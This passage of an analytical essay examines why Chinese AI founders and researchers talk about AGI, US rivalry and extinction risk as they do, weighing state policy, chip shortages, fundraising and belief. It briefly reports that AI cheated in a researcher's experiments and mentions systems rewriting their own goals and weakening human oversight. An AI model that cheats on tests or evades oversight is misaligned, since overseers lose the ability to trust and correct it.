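The table lists the main statements made before and after 16 November 2026. It omits the Tencent remark, which jacquesthibs published on 21 November, because it's unclear whether the scientist made it before or after the article.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Yan Junjie, founder of MiniMax | World AI Conference, Shanghai | One organisation owning AGI |
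| 7 November 2025 | Chen Deli, researcher at DeepSeek | Government-backed conference, Wuzhen | Loss of most human work |
| 10 January 2026 | Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot | Researchers in Beijing | A threat to humanity, raised as a question |
| 17 September 2026 | Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu | Public post | "High-risk changes" to software |
| 2 November 2026 (reported) | Tang Jie | Readers of a Taiwanese trade paper | Weaker human oversight |
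| **16 November 2026** | ***Qiushi* article** | **Party officials** | **AI that threatens human survival** |
| 2 December 2026 | Gao Wen, scientist and adviser | Policy forum, Hong Kong | Systems that rewrite their own goals |

Executives have not yet followed the Party press in mentioning extinction, but it is too early to conclude that they won't. Only nineteen days separate the article from 5 December, and many founders speak publicly just a few times a year. A press office would also have reason to wait for a more authoritative text than an article under a pen name.

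The rows above the article do show the founders and researchers shifting from talking about jobs and ownership to talking about supervising self-improving AI within about a year. Official warnings became sharper over the same months, but the technology also advanced. By September 2026, Tang had an agent rewriting Zhipu's own systems, which could have prompted him to think about oversight even without the warnings.

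### Why executives might stay silent

An executive who never mentions extinction may think the subject is unsafe to discuss, may not believe in the risk, or may see that raising alarm helps a competitor. Readers can't tell which from the silence alone, and each explanation leads to different expectations.

Fear of officials probably doesn't explain the executives' silence, because other people spoke publicly about the risk. On 4 July 2026 Zeng Yi, the academic whom the *People's Daily* had interviewed in January, told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that AI might replace people and cause human extinction, and that this risk had always existed. The news site Guancha used the remark as the headline of its report, *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). By then it was clear that Zeng's warnings brought him invitations.

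However, Zeng is a professor and risks less by speaking than a founder would. He has no chatbot that needs the Cyberspace Administration's approval and no shareholders who might be alarmed. His freedom to speak shows that censors had not banned discussion of the subject, but a cautious company lawyer might still advise a founder to avoid it.

There is better evidence that executives don't believe in catastrophic risk. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, which would affect what they fear. A founder who expects AI to be as capable as a good employee will think about jobs and supervision, as Chen and Tang did, and has less reason to worry about survival than someone who expects AI to become far more capable than people. Although AI cheated in Ma's own experiments, Ma calls talk of an AI doomsday exaggerated and says AI is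 essentially a tool. Gong told the Hong Kong forum that AI is an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable natural force.

But these are again the views of academics, and executives have not said outright that they consider extinction impossible. Alibaba's Wu expects machines to surpass people and is publicly optimistic about it, but he sells AI and so has reason to sound optimistic whatever he privately thinks.

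Rivalry with American companies best explains the silence about a slowdown. Amodei had said that his plan would widen America's lead, and the state press had already told readers that the campaign was about market share. Founders also had reason to avoid alarming investors. On 14 September a Yicai headline linked a sharp fall in the shares of the two leading model companies listed in Hong Kong, presumably Zhipu and MiniMax, to new fundraising and to the slowdown signals from abroad. Zhipu was selling new shares at the time for HK$714 each, down from HK$1,588 in July.

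This explanation also fits Tang's remarks in November. He was willing to discuss risks to oversight when the subject was Zhipu's own research and no American was asking him to stop. It explains much less well why Chinese executives kept quiet earlier. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng signed it, but no head of a major Chinese AI company did, even though nobody was then proposing to use safety rules to widen America's lead. However, the organisers were an American group and may not have asked many Chinese companies to sign.

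Executives probably keep quiet about slowing down more because of competitors and investors than because of officials. They seem to keep quiet about extinction more because they don't believe in the risk, though some may also fear displeasing officials. If a founder repeated *Qiushi*'s sentence, it would show that the subject had become safe to discuss, but not that the founder believed the sentence, because quoting the Party's journal is also a way to show loyalty.

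## Is policy the cause, or are chips, money and belief?

Chinese executives often use language similar to that in Beijing's AI plans, but the plans may not be the reason. Executives and planners face the same shortage of advanced chips and have the same abundance of factories, so they could reach similar views separately. Planners may also have borrowed ideas from the industry.

Policy is the cause if executives would have spoken differently about AGI, the United States or risk had Beijing issued different texts. Because this concerns only what executives say, it could be true of a founder who would pursue AGI under any plan but describes the work in the latest plan's terms. It also leaves out some kinds of state influence. An executive who avoids controversy because of what happened to Jack Ma would presumably have done so whatever the AI+ plan contained.

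### What each explanation predicts

| Comparison | If official language shapes what executives say | If something else does |
|---|---|---|
| The same speaker in public and in private | Bolder in private about AGI, rivalry or risk | Much the same in both |
| The same company at home and before investors | Application at home, AGI for investors | One message, or a message that follows what the company is selling |
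| Organisations close to the state and others | The closest talk least about AGI | Differences follow products and beliefs |
| Before and after an official text | Speech moves towards the new text | Speech moves with new models, share sales or chip supplies |

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of policy, because executives choose their audiences and several things usually change between speeches. In the last comparison, one case already counts against policy as the cause. Alibaba's Eddie Wu promised superintelligence a month after the AI+ plan, which didn't even mention AGI.

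### Liang Wenfeng behind closed doors

In July 2026 a 42-page transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and potential investors spread across Chinese social media. According to a note in the document, described by 姚 (2026) in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, the recording dates from 20 May, and software transcribed 3 hours and 44 minutes of audio, which an AI tidied up without separating the speakers. 姚 found no public audio. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the document is authentic, according to Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. But an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told a Chinese newspaper, the *National Business Daily*, that the meeting took place in May and the content was genuine. The transcript is therefore probably reliable on what Liang thinks, but less so on his exact words.

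Liang told the investors much the same about AGI as he had told reporters. He had called it DeepSeek's destination in his 2024 interview, and in the meeting he again called it the goal and gave more detail about how to reach it. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, which translates thirteen selected exchanges despite its title, he says each DeepSeek model should first of all help the company build the next one. He thinks this is the fastest way to AGI. He expects no sudden threshold but thinks progress may become "non-linear" as AI speeds up AI research.

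His talk of AI building AI went further than his interviews two years earlier, but coding agents had improved enormously since then. The subject was also already public, since Xiaomi's Luo Fuli had discussed self-evolving models at a state-backed forum two months before the meeting.

The AGI message did not stay private for long either. Two days after the meeting, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang was putting open-source AGI research ahead of commercialisation. After the transcript leaked, the state-owned outlet Yicai published the same message, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. State media had treated AGI as DeepSeek's purpose as early as January 2025, when CGTN (2025), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, included it in a short profile of Liang.

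Liang's private and public remarks differ most clearly on chips, which he discussed more frankly in the meeting. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* quotes him as saying that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", so larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than it did. He said DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware. Policy might well make a founder careful about what he says on self-reliance, but American export controls would give him just as strong a reason to keep the remark about noncompliant chips private.

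Liang apparently didn't raise the dangers of AGI; ChinaTalk found no mention of them in the four hours. If officials were the reason he never warns about catastrophe in public, he might have mentioned it here. His colleague Chen Deli was bolder in public, giving DeepSeek's bleakest forecast so far on a government-backed stage in Wuzhen.

However, a pitch to investors is a poor substitute for a private conversation. Investors ask about revenue and chips, and a founder asking them for billions has little reason to bring up disaster. Some of the money also came from the state. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, list the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund among that round's backers, and Liang may have chosen his words with such a fund in mind. Still, he doesn't seem to have expected publicity. Fan and Li report that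 DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because the online reports frustrated him.

A blog post by another DeepSeek employee contains a rare written example of self-censorship. Liu Shengyu, a researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, published the post on 13 September about living with superhuman AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu thought society might move towards either communism or the world of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game in which corporations hold most of the power. After a sentence on how communism would raise living standards, he broke off because he worried about the censors. He then wrote freely about AI taking over his own job and about a "cruel arms race" between companies.

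Liu is not an executive and may have been half joking, but he evidently thought communism was a riskier subject than superhuman AI.

### Zhipu and MiniMax before their investors

Companies are legally responsible for what they tell investors in a prospectus, so the prospectuses for Zhipu's and MiniMax's January 2026 Hong Kong listings are a natural place to check whether they describe AGI differently to investors than to the Chinese public. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. It would be hard to interpret, because Hong Kong prospectuses come out in Chinese as well as English, and mainland regulators and investors read them too. If Zhipu mentioned AGI less often in its prospectus than in interviews, legal caution would be as likely a reason as Beijing's policy.

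In a letter to staff dated 11 July, Zhipu's Tang Jie wrote that the company would spend two years on frontier research and would not try to make quick money from applications. Jiang (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, quotes him defining AGI as "the aggregation of all human intelligence". That is more ambitious than the usual definition, which compares AI with one person.

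Tang's letter called for "fully self-training" AI, and Zhipu's share-sale filing in September used the same term, so staff and investors heard the same technical goal. The letter may have gone further than the filing on safety. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists "extreme safety governance" as one of the plan's four priorities and reports that Tang singled out mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model reaches its decisions. Press accounts of the September filing mostly describe the training loop.

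The letter was close to a public statement, since reporters had it within two days and the founder of a listed company must expect that. It may not show, then, that Tang is freer to discuss safety inside the company.

MiniMax was just as open about AGI. In the same week, its founder, Yan Junjie, promised to take no salary until the company achieved it. Neither company seems to reserve talk of AGI for investors and talk about applications to everyone else, although the table suggests they would if policy were holding them back at home.

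### State laboratories and private ones

Laboratories that depend on the state are among the most enthusiastic about discussing AGI, though they should be the most reluctant if Beijing's preference for application discouraged such talk. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-affiliated laboratory, has predicted that "world models", which forecast how the surroundings will respond to an action, will become the main path to AGI. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, has described the stages by which AGI might develop. State-supported developers in Wuhan hope that AGI will emerge from using AI throughout the city, according to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*.

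These laboratories may still be following city policy, since cities fund work on 通用人工智能 even when the State Council leaves it out of its national plans. The term can mean general-purpose AI as well as AGI, so some of the laboratories may be promising less than they seem to be.

A closer comparison is between two laboratories that did similar work but described it differently. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute announced a system that feeds records of AI agents at work back into training. It also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax announced that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks both were attempting what Americans would call recursive self-improvement, though neither used the term. The institute tied its work to the AI+ plan's adoption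 targets, while MiniMax said only that it was close to "infinite agent scaling".

The plan seems to have affected how the state-backed institute justified its research. It doesn't explain why both the institute and MiniMax left out "self-improvement", because MiniMax had less need to please the officials who wrote the plan. Qian doesn't think either was hiding anything. Any software company wants to automate coding, and it can do so without a theory of AGI. With only two laboratories to compare, a difference in house style could also explain the result.

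Among companies, closeness to the state doesn't predict silence about AGI either. Qian reports that many researchers in China believe DeepSeek, and perhaps now Zhipu, are the only Chinese companies really pursuing AGI. Yet state-backed investors have put money into both.

### Scarce chips and plentiful factories

Qian's own explanation starts from what China has and lacks. American laboratories mostly expect AGI to come from AI that writes the code for better AI, which takes enormous computing power. Many Chinese researchers describe a slower process in which AI learns by acting in the physical world. In an interview shortly before Zhipu's listing, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that developers first build a "brain" that understands language, images and its surroundings. They then give it hands and feet so that it can act, and train it again on the results.

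This theory suits China. Its factories can build the robots, and local governments already fund centres where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks. A slow route to AGI also gives Chinese chipmakers time to catch up. Qian suggests that companies short of chips have an incentive to prefer theories of AGI in which chips won't soon decide the outcome.

This would explain some things that policy doesn't. The State Council asks for AI in factories, but it doesn't claim that factories will produce AGI. Wu did argue that, and Yan has said that AGI must by its nature handle images and sound as well as text. Both statements make sense for companies that can't outspend the Americans on chips.

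Liang's leaked remarks fit the theory poorly. According to ChinaTalk, he called world models irrelevant to reaching higher levels of intelligence. He expects DeepSeek to eventually work on robots, but only after AI can improve itself, and for now he considers coding agents the most important product. That order is close to the American one, though his company has complained about chip shortages for years. Zhipu's plan for its next model is also about software. Qian acknowledges that Chinese labs have not agreed on a single path and that DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots, so her pattern may describe scientists better than it describes the companies with the strongest models.

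Scarce chips better explain how executives talk about the United States. Justin Lin's low estimate of China's chances rested mainly on America's lead in computing power. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* explains that this lead lets the Americans train larger and more experimental models. Engineers who work at that disadvantage every day have reason to be modest even without government guidance.

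Even here, chips are only part of the explanation. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek also lagged in high-quality labelled data, the examples that people prepare for training, and that half of its core researchers were now labelling data. He said that improving the data took time, and that neither money nor chips limited the pace.

Chips and factories are also hard to separate from policy. Officials promoted robots as a route to AGI in Beijing's 2023 city measures, and local governments pay for the robot training centres. Brookings says industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus both push Chinese developers away from a simple race to AGI. An executive who talks about robots could be responding to either or both.

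### Money

A company under financial pressure can be expected to talk about applications when it is selling software, because customers pay for what AI can do now. When it is selling shares, it can be expected to talk about AGI, because investors pay for what the company might become.

The events of July 2026 fit the money explanation well. On 9 July, Cao (2026) reported in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* that Zhipu was seeking HK$31.4 billion from new shares. Tang's letter about putting AGI before quick profits followed two days later. Yan made his salary pledge while MiniMax was seeking about $2 billion after an 80% fall in its share price. The official texts on AGI hadn't changed since March, so they can't explain why both founders renewed their commitment in the same week.

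The goal had not put off Zhipu's investors. By 13 July the company's shares had risen twelvefold since January. But MiniMax's shares fell 17% that day to their lowest close since the listing, only days after Yan's pledge. The fall shows that promising AGI doesn't reliably hold up a share price, but it doesn't show that the pledge failed, because AI shares were falling across Hong Kong and the mainland.

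Liang spoke to both kinds of interest when an investor asked how he would balance AGI research against shareholders' demands. He said "we want it all". He hoped for a few hundred million dollars in revenue from business customers this year, and thought DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its models if AI progress ever stopped. He also said that the government "won't give me a single cent", so the company had to think about survival. ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally and thinks he was probably reassuring investors that DeepSeek would manage its money carefully.

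Money can't explain why DeepSeek chose to pursue AGI. When Liang announced the goal in 2023, his hedge fund was financing DeepSeek and he had no outside investors to persuade. ChinaTalk also reports that DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products last year because it put so little effort into them, which would be unusual for a company that talked about AGI only to raise its valuation. Financial pressure explains the timing and emphasis of founders' statements better than it explains their goals.

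### Belief

Martin Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, and calls himself an outlier for saying so. In Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, he points out that DeepSeek and Moonshot name AGI as their goal and that other labs talk about self-improvement on earnings calls. Companies make these public statements partly to impress investors, so they don't prove that the companies mean what they say.

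What founders do with their own money is better evidence. According to The Low Down, Liang put up 40% of DeepSeek's first outside funding round of 50 billion yuan, or about 20 billion yuan. A founder who thought AGI was a slogan would be unlikely to risk so much on a company that puts research before profit. He also had another motive, because the investment helped him keep control, as Jiang (2026) explains in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Yan's promise to give up his salary is weaker evidence, since most of a founder's wealth is usually in shares.

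Chorzempa also offers a reason for the companies' silence about catastrophe. He says they see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and use the solutions later. An executive who thought this way could believe in the danger and still say nothing about it, even without censorship. Tang's safety plan suggests that Zhipu, at least, doesn't intend to leave everything to others.

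Liang's remarks only partly support jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies expect AGI but not superintelligence. Liang talked about AGI, gradual progress and robots that meet everyday needs, which fits that impression. But when an investor asked whether AI could go beyond everything people know, he said he thought it could, and gave the example of a computer playing a Go move that no human had seen. He added that language models had shown no ceiling so far. Wu had promised superintelligence outright. Perhaps these founders expect AI to surpass people but don't think of that as a separate event that needs its own name or precautions.

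These beliefs probably didn't come from Beijing. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examined the 129 sources in "Way to AGI", a large Chinese online guide, and found that they mostly teach readers how prominent people in Silicon Valley think about AI. Only three of the sources focus explicitly on AGI, and just one of those, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is known mainly for warning that it could kill everyone. Chinese enthusiasts who learn from this guide would pick up Silicon Valley's ambitions more readily than its fears. Company founders have other sources of information, so the guide is only weak evidence of what shaped their beliefs.

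The Party leadership seems to have absorbed less of this thinking. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every AI development into a story about approaching AGI, while China's leaders look at new evidence without having settled on that conclusion. If he is right, founders and officials disagree about where AI is going. Executives who took their beliefs from policy would be closer to the leadership's view.

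### Did the companies influence Beijing?

Founders have several ways to reach policymakers. Before he became famous abroad, Liang was among those invited to give opinions on government policy, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity. Yan has also met the premier, Li Qiang, according to an essay from the newsletter High Capacity, mirrored on the site Personal Learnings. It isn't known whether either founder raised AGI. If they asked the premier to adopt it as a goal, they had little success, since his 2026 work report didn't mention it.

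Some executives also sit in the national legislature or its advisory body, where they can submit proposals. In March 2024 Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of the speech-recognition company iFlytek and a deputy to the National People's Congress, proposed a national development plan for 通用人工智能. Two years later the term appeared in the Five-Year Plan, in only one clause. Deputies submit thousands of suggestions every year, so this is weak evidence that his proposal influenced the plan, but he did ask for AGI in national policy before planners put it there.

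Companies have been more directly involved in standards. They helped write the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which includes a principle of preventing loss of control. When an executive later repeats that language, company engineers may have helped draft it.

Qian thinks scientists influenced the Five-Year Plan's clause on AGI more than companies did. The full sentence also lists multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and pairs general-purpose models with industry-specific ones. She finds close parallels in a 2025 speech on AGI by Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and in Zhou Bowen's 2024 idea of combining generalist and specialist models. She also points to Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025 and thinks of AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world.

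Some of these parallels are weaker than they look. "Swarm intelligence" (群体智能) was already a major heading in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, eight years before Zhang's speech, so the planners could have taken it from there. If Zheng's lecture had persuaded the leadership to adopt AGI, the AI+ plan four months later would probably have mentioned it.

The order of events doesn't show that the companies were the source of the clause either. Zhipu had named the goal years before the clause appeared, but so had Beijing's city-funded AGI institute, and the Politburo used the term a few weeks before Liang's first interview. The clause followed the companies' language, but it followed the language of state-funded scientists at least as closely, and those scientists had better access to the people who write plans.

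### The study that is missing

There seems to be no systematic study of what Chinese AI executives say about AGI, the United States or risk. Most of the evidence comes from a few famous speakers whom journalists chose to quote. Jaya Wen's working paper on corporate language and Party rhetoric shows that researchers can measure such language across many companies, and the same approach could work for AI.

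A study of this question would collect every public statement by the leaders of perhaps twenty Chinese AI companies since 2022, in the original Chinese where possible. It would record each statement's date, audience and host, and whether the company was raising money at the time. Readers who didn't know the dates would mark mentions of AGI, superintelligence, rivalry and catastrophe, and judge whether 通用人工智能 meant AGI or general-purpose AI.

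The researchers would have to measure the share of statements that mention a subject, not just the number, because many founders hardly speak in public, and their general silence doesn't show that they are avoiding AGI in particular. The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) reported that Liang had given no interviews and made no public comments in the month after his company became world-famous. OODAloop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng breaks his silence* notes that Chinese founders tend to avoid the media and concentrate on building models.

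The study would also need a comparison group, such as AI executives in Japan, South Korea and France, who follow the same technical news but have no reason to repeat Beijing's phrases. Suppose the proportion of Chinese statements that mention AGI rose from 20% to 35% in the six months after the Five-Year Plan, while the proportion in the other countries rose from 20% to 30%. Ten of the 15 percentage points would probably reflect changes that affected everyone, such as better models. The plan could have caused at most the other five, and the researchers would still have to check whether those came from a run of Chinese share sales or a change in chip supplies.

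Even a careful count would miss what executives decided not to say. Drafts of their speeches would help most in finding those omissions, especially drafts with comments from lawyers and press officers. A crossed-out sentence about superintelligence, with the reason noted beside it, would be better evidence than many finished speeches.
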